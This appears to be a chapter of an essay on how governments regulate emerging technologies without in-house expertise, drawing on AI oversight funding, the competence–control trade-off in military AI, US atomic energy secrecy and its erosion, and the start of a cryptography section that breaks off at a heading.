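# Governing Emerging Technologies When Regulators Lack Technical Expertise

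## What regulators need to know and who holds the knowledge

Governments often have to write rules for a technology that its builders understand far better than officials do. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that CAISI, the civilian centre in the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI, had a budget of about $10 million a year in 2026. Anthropic, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first six months of that year, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). At that rate, Anthropic spent the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget roughly every five hours.

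CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISSI during 2026. Its position is an example of information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. Officials faced this problem long before AI, when they tried to control nuclear energy, codes, warships and chemical plants. Their responses ranged from bringing the experts into government and shutting everyone else out to letting companies judge their own products. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, attributes much of the gap to competition in the case of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies keep what they know about their models from rivals, and therefore from officials too. The information that does become public tends to circulate among specialists.

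### Four things to know

A regulator needs to know what technology exists, how it works, what it could do next, and what a violation would look like. This knowledge comes from different sources, and some of it is much harder to get than the rest.

To find out what exists, regulators mostly need an inventory of who has the technology, how much they have, and how good it is. They can demand reports, buy the product or send spies. Learning how the technology works takes longer, but papers, patents and textbooks explain much of it, and a consultant can explain some of the rest.

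Regulators need forecasts of what the technology could do next. One of IFP's examples is the question of how capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have to be to pose an unacceptable biosecurity risk. Nobody can look up the answer because it depends on models that do not exist yet and on what people would manage to do with them.

Violations are hardest to recognise when a technology is dual-use, with both civilian and military purposes. South Africa sent young scientists abroad in the early 1960s, some of them under a US programme to spread peaceful nuclear knowledge. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) recounts how the country later turned its civilian technology into a weapons programme. An inspector watching the students in 1962 would have seen nothing forbidden.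 Carrigan also describes governments watching for the wrong thing. After 1991 the United States paid Russian weapons scientists to stay at home, for fear that they would sell their skills abroad. Few people monitored who was entering Russia to learn, and by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

With AI, there is less agreement even on where a violation would begin. Military planners can point to a physical difference between a conventional weapon and a nuclear one. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, finds no comparable line for AI, because nobody can demonstrate when a machine becomes "intelligent" and there is no agreement on what general machine intelligence would be.

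### Why documents are not enough

Expertise is the ability to make technical claims about a technology and to tell good claims from bad ones. Some of it is written down. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and which documents do not fully convey. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in the mid-twentieth century and summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell".

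Most of the evidence on tacit knowledge comes from nuclear physics. In the 1930s the Berkeley group that invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers on it, yet laboratories elsewhere often could not build one until they hired somebody who had worked at Berkeley. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* also describes a later case from the US weapons programme. When the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the written knowledge of the first, Los Alamos. They wanted to try new materials and techniques. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to bring down the test tower.

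*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if design stopped and no new generation of designers learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. Physicists had underestimated how hard the design work would be. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

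Tacit knowledge matters most for forecasting and for spotting violations. According to Dennis, the US laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level. In those years designers acquire what they call judgment, the ability to say what a seemingly minor change to a design will do. A regulator needs the same skill to assess what a technology could do next. Even the best designers' predictions are not very exact, and they are often content when a test comes within 25 per cent of what they predicted.

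Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War shows why violations can be hard to detect. Dennis thinks that intelligence agencies misread Iraq's programme because they did not understand how skilled its engineers were. The agencies apparently expected Iraq to start where other states had left off, but it was enriching uranium with calutrons, the machines that the United States had used in the Second World War. Small details of practice can be just as hard to see from outside. Iranian engineers had plenty of information on building centrifuges, but a significant number of their machines destroyed themselves until, Carrigan reports, the engineers found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands. Traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. An inspector who knew centrifuges only from drawings would be unlikely to think of asking whether technicians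 wore gloves.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders can learn a good deal without hands-on experience. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s exercise in which Livermore asked three physicists with no weapons experience to design a credible bomb from unclassified material, and they produced a design. Nobody had to build it, so the exercise is better evidence that capable outsiders can learn how a weapon works from reading than that they could make one. Dennis himself calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" and not a show stopper. Tacit knowledge also matters less as a technology matures. PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, and now runs on a machine that laboratories buy. A regulator of a mature technology can therefore learn much of it from equipment and manuals. For an emerging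 technology, a small number of people still hold the know-how, and most of them have other job offers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed bringing them in for "tours of duty", which would at least bring some tacit knowledge into government temporarily.

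### Who holds the knowledge, and what they gain

Technical knowledge of a sensitive technology is usually held by military and intelligence bodies, by industry, or by a looser civilian group of government agencies, diplomats and universities, and each of these three groups has reasons to want it.

Technical knowledge gives the military and intelligence services a lead over rival states. It also gives them authority at home, since a legislator who cannot check a claim about a weapon more or less has to accept it. Companies gain revenue and an advantage over competitors, and a company whose regulator depends on its own account of its product also gains freedom to act. Civilian agencies and diplomats gain a say in decisions that soldiers or firms would otherwise make alone. University scientists have tended to want autonomy. Polanyi's interest in tacit knowledge was political from the start.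 He argued that if the knowledge that matters is too personal for a state to possess, the state cannot sensibly direct science and should leave it to scientists.

These interests affect what the experts say. Spinardi (1998) argues in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that the content and significance of weapons knowledge are always open to debate in principle, and that the disagreements align with social interests. So a government that lacks its own experts has to find somebody who knows and also allow for that person's stake in the answer. Economists have studied this second difficulty as a problem of biased advice.

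An official monopoly on expertise exists when only government bodies, or people they clear, can make or check technical claims about a technology. This removes the state's dependence on industry, but it creates a new knowledge gap within the state between officials with clearance and everyone who has to rely on them, including most of the legislature.

Kreps is less worried about legislators' ignorance, at least for consumer technology. Only 7 per cent of members of the US Congress elected in 2016 reported a background in science or engineering, but Congress has long practised what political scientists call fire-alarm oversight, in which it leaves others to notice trouble and responds when they raise the alarm. In 2007 Facebook introduced Beacon, a feature that tracked purchases on other websites and announced them to the buyer's friends. A researcher who had been testing the site's privacy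 settings published what it did, and almost 70,000 people signed a petition. Facebook changed the feature within weeks and eventually shut it down, without any regulator having to understand the code. However, this method depends on outsiders being able to examine the product and on people being able to survive the harm and complain about it, and neither condition holds for a secret weapon.

### The competence–control trade-off

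A government that cannot or will not build a monopoly has to work through people it does not fully command. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, give the most developed account of how governments do this. They start from a theory of indirect governance, in which a "governor" such as a state relies on "intermediaries" such as firms. More capable outside experts are harder to control, and tighter control reduces what they can contribute, so a government can have a good deal of either competence or control but cannot maximise both.

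Control here means that a state can prevent shirking and slippage. Firms shirk when they put in less effort than they should. Slippage occurs when they develop or use a technology in ways the state does not want, such as selling it to a rival. Johansen and Kruck distinguish four modes of control, based on whether the state commands or induces firms and whether it works by building capacity or by making rules.

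- **Collaborative capacity-building:** the state pools its own resources with those of private experts, and gives them a stake in continuing to cooperate.
- **Soft regulation:** the state endorses voluntary guidelines and codes of conduct, writes few and flexible terms into its contracts, and does not enforce the guidelines.
- **Centralised capacity-building:** the state develops expertise in-house until it could do without the private experts.
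- **Hard regulation:** the state leaves the work to private experts but binds them with precise obligations, monitoring and sanctions.

In this theory, a government's choice of mode depends on technological change and geopolitical competition. Technological change is strong when it is fast and driven by breakthroughs, and moderate when it is slow and incremental. Strong change led by the private sector leaves generalist officials without the knowledge to build a substitute, so it pushes them towards rules, preferably light ones that do not slow the experts down. Geopolitical competition depends on how evenly military power is spread among leading states and how threatening they think each other's intentions are. Strong competition makes governments more willing to spend heavily and less willing to tolerate firms that might do business with a rival, so it pushes them towards command and in-house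 capacity. When both drivers are strong, policymakers want both competence and control, so they keep the rules but add command.

| Technological change | Geopolitical competition | What policymakers put first | Expected mode | US period assigned to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Neither; the trade-off is mild | Collaborative capacity-building | 1990s |
| Strong | Moderate | Competence | Soft regulation | 2000s to mid-2010s |
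| Moderate | Strong | Control | Centralised capacity-building | Mid to late 2010s |
| Strong | Strong | Both; the trade-off is intense | Hard regulation | Early 2020s |

None of these arrangements is stable. Each requires policymakers to give up something else they want, so Johansen and Kruck expect dissatisfaction to build and lead to reforms that often contradict earlier ones.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

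They tested the theory on US policy towards autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. To measure competition, they compared US and Chinese military spending and read how US officials described China. To measure technological change, they used patent counts, the computing power used to train AI models, and policy reports that called an advance revolutionary. They said in advance that they would consider the theory falsified if drivers and modes did not move together.

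In the 1990s the United States outspent China about thirteen to one, and AI research was coming out of a long slump. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, led the field together with universities and firms. The results were mixed. The Pentagon abandoned an early attempt to build a weapon that could loiter and find its own targets, and DARPA ended a large computing programme that had fallen short of its goals.

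During the 2000s the average yearly number of AI patents almost tripled, and the US drone arsenal grew forty-fold between 2002 and 2010. Competition with China still looked mainly economic. The government encouraged private work and mostly let firms write their own rules. DARPA's prize contests for self-driving vehicles, held from 2004 to 2007, helped advance the technology, and within a few years car and software companies dominated it. The Army meanwhile gave Boeing a partner-like role in Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked crewed and uncrewed vehicles that the Pentagon eventually cancelled. Congress's audit office warned in 2009 that such a relationship makes oversight harder when the government is "disadvantaged in terms of workforce and skills". This is probably the study's clearest example of a lack of expertise leading to a lack of control.

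By 2015 the ratio of US to Chinese spending had fallen to 3.7 to one, from about seven to one in 2010, and officials were talking of a new "Sputnik moment". The Pentagon put more money into its own research agencies and in 2018 set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. It struggled to hire because the private sector competed better for talent. After several changes of requirements, the Navy's planned semi-autonomous combat drone was scaled back to a drone for refuelling crewed aircraft.

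In the early 2020s, AI patents rose by 62.7 per cent in one year. In 2023, industry produced over 70 per cent of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems. The Pentagon bought more from private firms and supervised them more closely. It kept a list of approved drones and tightened its testing requirements. The government also barred agencies from buying Chinese drones and banned exports of AI chips to China.

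The sequence fits the theory only if the late 2010s count as a time of moderate technological change, and the evidence for that is thin. Patents did level off and dipped around 2016. Johansen and Kruck also say that computing power grew at its old pace until the 2020s, when it began to double every 3.4 months. But the 3.4-month figure comes from an analysis OpenAI published in 2018, covering training runs since 2012, so the acceleration falls in the years they classify as moderate. If change was already strong then, under their scheme hard regulation should have come several years earlier than it did.

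Johansen and Kruck are more convincing against rival explanations. One is that institutions in a young field change easily because few people have a stake in them yet. They accept that this made reform easier, but it does not explain why the reforms kept reversing direction. A second explanation, party politics, fits the dates poorly. Light regulation began under George W. Bush and continued through Barack Obama's first term, the build-up of in-house capacity started in Obama's second term and peaked under Donald Trump, and hard regulation began under Joe Biden. The third is that US firms lobbied for protection from foreign competitors. Bans on Chinese drones helped US producers, but US firms were at the forefront throughout, and some of them lost business because of the chip export controls.

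### One country and one field

Johansen and Kruck chose the United States because they expected both pressures to be strong there, so the case helps show how the mechanism works but is weak evidence of how common it is. Each of the four combinations of drivers also occurs only once, so the study cannot separate their effect from other changes between the 1990s and the 2020s. They expect similar patterns in India, Israel and the United Kingdom, and perhaps in China, but leave the comparison to others. They also accept that the trade-off disappears where a country has too little private expertise to draw on, or no interest in controlling it. *The competence–control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (Rittberger, 2024) provides some support for the general idea by applying it to the many outside bodies that member governments rely on to regulate the common market.

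The choice of field matters at least as much. A defence ministry is a customer and can withhold payment from a contractor that ignores its terms, whereas a civilian safety regulator usually buys little or nothing from the firms it oversees. Recent US policy on frontier AI suggests this difference may be important. Technological change and rivalry with China are both strong, which on this theory should produce hard regulation. Yet ABC News reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will monitor them. The pact is soft regulation by Johansen and Kruck's definitions, although a single pact is not a prevailing mode of control.

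## How the US government built and lost a monopoly on atomic knowledge

The voluntary safety pact leaves most knowledge of frontier models with the companies that build them. In the 1940s the US government did nearly the opposite with atomic energy. It owned the nuclear material, paid for most of the research and made it a crime to pass on much of what the researchers learned. Few governments have come closer to a monopoly on expertise. The monopoly began to weaken within ten years, largely because the government also wanted a nuclear industry, whose engineers would need to share what they knew.

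### Secrecy, money and uranium

According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, nuclear physicists in the United States themselves adopted a policy of secrecy well before the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion at the time, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the first attempts to bring the bomb under international control. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was first responsible for building the plants and later took over research, weapon design, security and intelligence. He divided the work so that most people knew only their own part. Firms and universities did much of it under contract, so a good deal of the knowledge was held by people who weren't on the government payroll, but only people with clearance could use or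 discuss it.

Groves also tried to corner the raw materials. In December 1945 he claimed that the trust that bought ore for the United States and its allies controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output and 65 per cent of its thorium. The richest ore came from the Belgian Congo's Shinkolobwe mine, which disappeared from maps in the 1940s (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

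In August 1945 the government published the Smyth report, an account of the basic science behind the bomb. Officials kept the power to decide what stayed secret, and they hoped that releasing this much would satisfy the public and ease pressure from scientists to release the rest.

### The fight over military or civilian control

After the war, Congress had to decide who would run the programme. The military-backed May–Johnson bill of October 1945 proposed a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit, with heavy penalties for security breaches. Many Manhattan Project scientists feared they would still be working under Groves's rules, and about thirty of them went to Washington that autumn to lobby. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a full-time commission of civilians. Supporters of civilian control argued, among other things, that other countries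 would not believe American offers of international control if soldiers ran the programme at home.

In February 1946 the press reported that Soviet spies in Canada had obtained atomic information. Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have leaked the story, though they also mention the FBI as a possible source. Public opinion moved towards the military, and for a time President Truman declined to support civilian control. McMahon kept his civilian commission but had to accept a Military Liaison Committee to advise it. The section on the "dissemination" of information in his first draft became a section on its "control" in the version that passed.

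Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the laboratories, plants and weapons. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress would oversee the commission. The Act gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction.

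The Act also created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material to generate power, except what the Commission chose to release. Restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, whoever had produced it, whereas ordinary military information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Lawyers later called such data "born secret". Read literally, the rule applied even to a physicist with no government money and no clearance who worked out a new way of enriching uranium at home. Anyone who passed on restricted data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also banned exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This shut out Britain,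 which had helped to build the bomb.

Civilians now ran the monopoly, but it was about as strong as before. Most members of Congress had to rely on the eighteen who sat on the Joint Committee. An outside physicist who doubted one of the Commission's estimates had no legal way to see the data behind it.

### How the Acheson committee learned the subject

While Congress argued over domestic control, the State Department had to prepare for United Nations talks on international control of atomic energy. In January 1946 it set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. Groves sat on it, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had managed wartime science, but the diplomats knew almost nothing about the subject. Acheson suggested appointing a board of consultants. Groves objected and tried to have his own technical advisers do the work.

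Acheson got the board he wanted, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency, chaired it. The other members were a telephone company president, senior executives from Monsanto and General Electric, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Oppenheimer began by teaching the others how atomic energy worked. The board then visited the government's uranium enrichment site at Oak Ridge and the laboratory at Los Alamos, and spent days questioning scientists, industrial experts and geologists.

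The result, after about seven weeks, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) write that they had expected only to list options with their strengths and weaknesses, but ended up agreeing unanimously on a plan. They thought that other laymen could repeat the process with suitable help from experts, and urged the politicians responsible to test the conclusions for themselves.

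This is an encouraging precedent for officials who lack expertise, with two reservations. The board had full access to secret facts and had to leave some of them out of the published report, so nobody without clearance could fully repeat the exercise. Oppenheimer was also both the main teacher and the main author. His colleagues could question his reasoning, but they probably could not have caught a technical mistake.

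### Why inspection alone would fail

Like most people who thought about the problem in 1946, the consultants started from the idea that countries would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The consultants concluded that this could not work as long as each country ran its own atomic industry.

Their argument starts from the fact that atomic energy is dual-use. Much of the route from uranium ore to reactor fuel is the same as the route to a bomb. A country that had only promised not to make weapons could legally own mines, enrichment plants and reactors that produce plutonium. Inspectors would then have to work out at every stage what the country intended to do with them, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough.

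Inspection would take many people. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, the type that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge. The inspectors would have to check staff as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

They also doubted that the agency could hire the right people. Able scientists would not want to spend their careers auditing and looking for evidence of bad faith. The report calls the motive for such work "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task", and compares the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads. But a new and growing field could attract good people, as the airlines had.

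Even a well-staffed inspectorate would fall behind. Inspectors would not know how to look for a kind of factory they had never heard of, and a country that discovered a new method would hide it. The control agency therefore had to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade it. The consultants gave the example of Oak Ridge, whose plants were hard to hide because they were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. Enrichment plants would probably always be that conspicuous, they wrote, but no law of nature required it, and the agency had to be the first to know if that changed.

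The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made material suitable for bombs, and do its own research, including on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could carry on safer activities, such as operating small research reactors, under licence.

This would simplify verification a good deal. If the Authority alone could legally mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The Authority could also choose plant designs that were easy to audit, and leave a deposit in the ground if it could not account properly for the output. Its engineers would see what was going on at licensed reactors when they visited to give technical advice. The consultants expected this to work far better than formal inspection.

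### How well the argument has held up

Later events support the claim about keeping up with the technology. Gas centrifuges eventually allowed uranium to be enriched in much smaller buildings with a fraction of the electricity, so an inspector still looking for another Oak Ridge would have missed them. Iraq's calutrons show a related problem, because the unexpected method was an old one. Iraq was under international inspection throughout the 1980s, but inspectors visited only the sites it had declared.

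The claim that the control body must do the research itself looks weaker. In 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Summerscales describes as a weaker version of the proposed Authority. It does not own the world's nuclear material. Wu noted in 1972 that its inspectors were professional specialists in safeguarding nuclear material rather than the researcher-inspectors the consultants had imagined. IAEA inspectors also get much of their technical skill from outside the agency. Los Alamos trains all of them to use instruments that measure nuclear material without damaging it, and its staff originally developed many of those instruments.

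So a control body can borrow expertise instead of producing it, but it then relies on a member state with its own interests, in this case on a weapons laboratory. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the body needs to know. A laboratory can teach it to measure a known material, which is a fairly settled skill. The consultants' argument is much stronger for recognising a new route to a bomb, because that requires the kind of judgment that Dennis found takes weapons designers years of practice.

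The consultants also made at least one serious technical error. To separate safe activities from dangerous ones, they relied on Oppenheimer's suggestion of "denaturing", which meant mixing fissionable material with another isotope so that it would still work in a reactor but would be very hard to use in a bomb. They warned that a country could remove the added isotope with a large effort, and that new discoveries might change their assessment. Other scientists criticised the idea almost at once. Twelve days after the report came out, a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that Groves had brought together leading Manhattan Project scientists to assess how much safety denaturing offered. Zaidi and Dafoe call the reliance on denaturing misguided, and think that people could plausibly have seen this at the time.

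The plan also assumed that rich uranium ore was rare enough for one body to control, but prospectors soon found it in unexpected places.

### The Baruch Plan and the UN talks

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He recruited bankers and a mining engineer as advisers. Lilienthal's consultants declined to stay on under him, partly because they wanted to remain free to criticise. John Hancock, one of the bankers, thought that scientists were "unbending" and that they carried this trait into politics. Baruch also recruited Richard Tolman, a physicist who had advised Groves, but the people who understood the plan best were no longer responsible for it.

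Baruch announced his version in June. It kept an international authority that would do research to stay ahead of new developments, but gave less attention to combining research with inspection, which was how the consultants had proposed to find good staff. Mining companies had complained about international ownership, so the authority would now have "dominion" over uranium, a vaguer term that left room for private and national mines. Baruch also added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them in the Security Council.

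The Soviet Union rejected the plan and proposed banning and destroying all atomic weapons before working out the controls. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said that the proposed inspections were incompatible with national sovereignty.

When the political negotiations stalled, the UN commission handling them turned to a committee of scientists. In October 1946 the committee reported that it had found no scientific reason to think that effective control was technically impossible. But most of its information came from the United States, mainly from the Smyth and Acheson–Lilienthal reports. The Soviet member called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because this information was incomplete. He was right that it was incomplete, and American secrecy made it harder for the United States to prove its own case.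 The Acheson–Lilienthal report, for example, disclosed that thorium, used with uranium, could help to produce an atomic explosive. It did not explain that neutrons turn thorium into the fissionable isotope uranium-233, a fact that was still classified.

In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union voted against the commission's second report in 1947. The two sides still disagreed over issues including whether the authority should have the right to do research on atomic weapons. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

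No one tried the consultants' idea of a research-led inspectorate, so its failure at the UN is little evidence of whether it would have worked. Wu sees it as a rare attempt to combine technical and diplomatic needs, but concludes that larger obstacles kept it from having any positive influence on the outcome. She partly blames American planners, who worked out what effective control would require but hardly considered what the Soviet Union might accept. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined because the two governments disagreed on much else.

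Lilienthal later criticized the whole approach. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* describes 1963 lectures in which Lilienthal said that he and others had followed "an illusion about the Atom". Because the bomb was such a radical advance in physics, they had assumed that an equally radical "Grand Solution" must exist in politics.

### What secrecy did to official judgment

Zaidi and Dafoe draw mixed conclusions about the experts. Nobody could have written the Acheson–Lilienthal plan without a scientist, and scientists were better than Groves at predicting when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Bush and Conant estimated three to four years, while Groves usually said twenty. The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. But the scientists had little influence once decisions moved to Truman and the people around him. They were unprepared for both the spy scare and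 Baruch's appointment, and diplomats often thought them naive. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend that technical experts have a central part in drafting policy and spend time learning how politics works.

Secrecy made Groves hard to challenge, because he could win an argument by pointing out that his opponents did not have the facts. His confidence about the Soviet bomb depended partly on his efforts to buy up uranium, which he treated as a state secret. People who suspected that the Soviet Union could find enough good ore therefore could not properly dispute his estimate, and it reached Truman and the public with the authority of the man who was supposed to know most.

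Secrecy hurt the armed forces as well. In January 1946 military planners planned for an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 98 atomic bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. The planners did not know this, because the size of the stockpile was kept secret from them. Truman himself was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few bombs there were.

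Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that governments should weigh any extension of secrecy carefully and add safeguards so that a range of people can still examine the evidence. They accept that secrecy sometimes helps cooperation, for example when leaders want to make an offer that a hostile public would punish. Their evidence comes from one episode and mostly from the American side. Even so, the stockpile example is hard to dismiss, because an official monopoly on expertise is supposed to give the state better information than anyone else has, and this one left the state's own planners guessing about the stockpile.

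### The 1954 Act and the new employers

The government had to loosen its monopoly once it wanted companies to build power stations. In his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share some nuclear know-how with other countries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then allowed American companies to build and own reactors under licence. It required the Commission to keep reviewing restricted data and release whatever it safely could, and it let companies apply for access to some of what stayed secret. Weapons information stayed restricted and was still born secret. The Act also made the Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, which were difficult to combine.

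At a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, governments released a large amount of reactor research. Universities set up nuclear engineering departments, and Westinghouse and General Electric trained their own specialists. American utilities ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967. Reactor specialists could now work for a manufacturer, a utility, a university or a state government. The Commission could no longer end a technical argument by controlling access to information or jobs.

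In *Chain Reaction*, the historian Brian Balogh (1991) gives the best-known general explanation of what followed. He argues that professional experts and federal administrators came to depend on each other after the war. The experts received money and a protected place to work, and the administrators received technical capacity and authority. Balogh calls this arrangement the "proministrative state". It worked well while the experts settled their disagreements in private. But because coal was cheap, there was little natural demand for nuclear power, and the Commission had to create a market. As the programme grew, it drew in more kinds of specialist, such as health physicists and ecologists, and more public bodies, each with its own standards. Disagreements that had once stayed inside the Commission became public, and opponents of nuclear power could take up arguments that experts had been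 having for years.

On this account, the Commission undermined its own monopoly by expanding. This explains where the critics' technical arguments came from, but it explains less well why so many people were ready to listen to them around 1970. At that time the environmental movement was growing, trust in government was falling, and federal courts had begun to enforce new environmental laws against the Commission. Both the Commission's expansion and this political climate seem necessary to explain the loss of the monopoly, because public distrust alone would not have given the critics a detailed case on reactor cooling.

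### Dissent in the Commission's own laboratories

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, where the Commission had asked Gofman to set up a programme on the health effects of radiation. In 1969 Ernest Sternglass, a physicist in Pittsburgh, claimed that fallout from weapons tests had killed 400,000 infants. Tamplin checked the claim and estimated about 4,000 deaths. Commission officials were happy for him to publish his criticism of Sternglass, but pressed him to leave out his own estimate.

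Gofman and Tamplin then turned to the Commission's radiation limits. They eventually estimated that if everyone in the country received the average dose the rules allowed, an extra 32,000 people would die of cancer each year. The Commission replied that reactors released far less than the limit, so nobody would receive such a dose. This was a fair point about actual exposure, but it did not justify the limit. In 1971 the Commission proposed much stricter targets for reactor emissions. The following year a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the most likely figure at about 6,000 deaths and said the existing limit was unnecessarily high. Gofman and Tamplin had probably overestimated the risk about fivefold, but they were right that the rule needed changing. Tamplin meanwhile lost most of his research staff, and Gofman left the laboratory in 1973.

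The dispute over emergency cooling did more damage. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat through radioactive decay and can melt unless an emergency system quickly floods the core. Engineers had relied on the containment building to hold any release, but reactors had become so large that a molten core might break through it, so the emergency system had to work. In 1970 and 1971, researchers in Idaho tested such a system on a small model, and most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

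The Commission issued interim safety criteria in June 1971. Local groups challenged them in one licensing case after another, so in January 1972 the Commission opened a single national hearing to settle the matter. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, supplied the challengers' technical case. Its main representatives were Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, who had studied economics. Neither was a reactor engineer, and they learned the subject from published reports, internal documents and conversations with people in the Commission's laboratories.

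Scientists from Oak Ridge and Idaho told the hearing that the experiments and computer models did not support as much confidence as the Commission had expressed. Internal papers showed that some of its own regulatory staff had similar doubts. The Commission could have dismissed an outside critic as uninformed, but it had paid for these scientists' research and relied on it. Its problem was a version of the competence–control trade-off. It needed specialists who knew enough to find faults in the models, and it could not stop them from describing those faults under oath.

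The hearing ended in July 1973 after more than 20,000 pages of testimony. The final rule was only moderately stricter. For example, it lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The hearing damaged the Commission's reputation more than it changed the rule, because it made the conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power very visible. In October 1974 Congress voted to split the Commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over safety, and a separate agency for research and weapons. Congress abolished the Joint Committee three years later.

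### The Progressive case

By then the government had given up its monopoly on reactor knowledge, but it still claimed one on knowledge of the hydrogen bomb. A small magazine, *The Progressive*, tested that claim in 1979 when it planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on the weapon's basic principle. Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had pieced it together from published material, visits to weapons plants and interviews. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate on nuclear policy.

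The government went to court to stop publication. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it did not have to show that Morland had stolen the information, which counted as restricted data even if he had worked it out himself. In March a federal judge in Wisconsin issued an injunction, a very rare case of an American court forbidding publication in advance. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, which could not be reversed.

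To win, however, the government had to argue that the article was accurate enough to be dangerous, and in doing so it told everyone following the news that Morland was broadly right. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, supported the government, but physicists at Argonne National Laboratory said that a competent person could work out the main ideas from public sources. A researcher helping the defence then found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake.

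In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The article explained a principle but did not provide the tacit knowledge needed to build a working weapon, so it is hard to say how much harm the injunction could have prevented had it held. The restricted-data rule is still law. Because the case was dropped, no appeals court decided whether the government can lawfully silence someone who never had access to a secret.

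## Cryptography, from the NSA's monopoly to the AI laboratories

When Morland wrote his article, cryptographers were already arguing with the government over the right to publish their own discoveries. For about two decades after its founding in 1952, the US National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency responsible for making and breaking codes, employed most of the Americans who did serious work on ciphers. It had much weaker legal tools than the Atomic Energy Commission. No law made a new cipher secret from the moment it was created, and cryptography didn't require a controlled material like uranium. The NSA's monopoly depended on classification, its position as the main employer, and the small number of people outside government who cared about the subject.

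### What the NSA knew about DES

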